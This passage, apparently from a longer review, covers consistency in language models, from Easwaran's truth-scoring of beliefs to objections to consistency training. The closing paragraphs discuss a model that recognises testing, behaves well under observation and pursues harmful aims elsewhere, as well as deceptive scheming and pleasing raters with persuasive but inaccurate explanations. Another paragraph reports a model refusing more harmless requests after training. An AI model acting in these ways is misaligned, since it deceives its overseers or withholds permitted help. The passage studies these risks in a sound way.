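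Some philosophers go further and doubt that consistency matters for its own sake. According to Daoust (2020), Niko Kolodny argues that what matters is having true beliefs and avoiding false ones, and that consistent beliefs can all be false. But even someone who cares only about truth has a reason to avoid some inconsistencies. Easwaran (2015), in *Dr. Truthlove*, scores a set of beliefs by adding $R$ points for each true belief and subtracting $W$ for each false one. Believing a claim that has probability $p$ of being true changes the expected score by $pR - (1-p)W$, so believing it raises the expected score if $p > W/(R+W)$.

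With $R = 1$ and $W = 9$, the threshold is 90%. Believing both a claim and its negation always scores −8, while believing neither scores 0, so the contradiction is a mistake whatever the facts are. But all 101 verdicts in the example are above the threshold, because each answer has a 95% chance of being right and there is a 99.4% chance that at least one is wrong. Dropping any of these verdicts would lower the expected score. By this standard, a model makes no mistake when it believes each of its answers and also believes that at least one of them is wrong.

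### How graded probabilities help

A model that gives probabilities instead of "Yes" or "No" can express all of this consistently. It can give each answer a 95% chance of being right and give a 0.6% chance that they are all right. Its expected number of wrong answers should be about five, whether or not the errors are independent. Developers could train it to keep such estimates consistent.

The laws of probability still constrain small sets of claims tightly. Easwaran points out that if two claims each have a probability of 0.99, the probability that both are true must be at least 0.98. For three claims it must be at least 0.97, but for 100 claims it can be anything from 0 to 0.99. This fits a reply that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests on Kyburg's behalf, that joint inconsistency is tolerable when spread over many beliefs but not when concentrated in a few. An answer and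 the verdict on it are only two claims, so the paradox doesn't justify conflicts between them, though there may be another justification if the answer was only the model's best guess.

Easwaran also raises problems for the graded answer. It is unclear what degrees of belief are, why they should obey the laws of probability, and where the threshold for belief should lie. Real people also fall short of the mathematical ideal. A language model has exact token probabilities, but they depend partly on wording and aren't always consistent with each other. The threshold matters whenever a system must turn a probability into a decision, such as whether to show an answer to a user. A developer can set it according to how harmful an error would be, but shouldn't then require the decisions to be consistent across a whole batch.

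### Objections to optimising for consistency

Pres and colleagues raise several objections to their own proposal, including that it may only move the difficulty, because someone still has to write the consistency function and find related prompts. They argue that language models can do much of this work, since judging whether two replies are consistent is easier than writing a consistent reply. This argument has limits, because Liao and colleagues' judges often contradicted themselves about whether a reply broke a rule.

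Another objection is that a model can satisfy the constraint with empty or evasive outputs, for example by answering every question vaguely or always saying "Yes". Pres and colleagues suggest training for consistency alongside an ordinary objective that rewards helpful and specific replies. Alternatively, developers can add consistency training at the end and penalise the model for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. These safeguards help but don't remove the problem. *Self-CTRL* included a similar reward, yet behaviour training still made its model refuse more harmless requests.

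Consistency can also reduce a model's useful flexibility. A doctor and a child who ask about the same medicine need different answers, and a rule that treats their questions as equivalent would penalise a model for giving them. Pres and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows when consistency makes a model more reliable and when it makes the model too rigid. They argue that in high-stakes work, where people can't rely on a system they don't understand, it may be worth losing some accuracy to have a model that can explain its behaviour consistently.

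A consistency function can itself allow for differences between users. In one example, users state which group's values they hold. The model has to treat members of the same group alike, but it loses points if it gives two groups the same answer when their values require different ones. Someone still has to decide in advance which differences matter.

Training for agreement may also become less useful as models grow. Researchers have often built symmetries and other rules into the design of their models, only for larger general-purpose models to overtake them. Pres and colleagues reply that their method constrains what a model does, not its design, so the model can still benefit from more data and computing power like any other. Whether the constraints will remain useful in larger models has to be tested.

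If developers fit the consistency function to human ratings, the model may learn to please the raters. Plausible explanations easily persuade people, so raters could reward a model for a convincing account of its behaviour instead of an accurate one. Pres and colleagues accept this risk and recommend using human feedback sparingly. They add that a model whose explanations are consistent with its visible behaviour may still be dishonest.

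Their most far-reaching objection concerns *agency*, the capacity to pursue goals over time. A model could keep many descriptions of itself consistent by storing a single representation of what it is and how it tends to act, which would be more compact than storing a separate fact for each situation. Strong training for consistency might therefore encourage a stable self-model. A system that had such a self-model and knew how developers test AI could recognise that it is the one being tested. If it also had harmful aims, it could behave well under observation and pursue those aims at other times.

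Pres and colleagues don't consider this objection decisive, since agency isn't harmful in itself. They recommend testing for deception and for models' awareness of their own situation. They also argue that a model trained to describe itself accurately should be easier to oversee, because it might report an intention to deceive. The more situations the consistency checks cover, the harder it should be for a model to keep up a false account of itself.

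That argument works only if the checks include situations in which the model would misbehave. A model that behaves well in every test and describes itself as well-behaved passes every check, even if it misbehaves elsewhere. Africa and Mani expect deceptive scheming to be a coherent fault, and they think consistency training tends to strengthen coherent faults, but they didn't test this on any of their 108 models.
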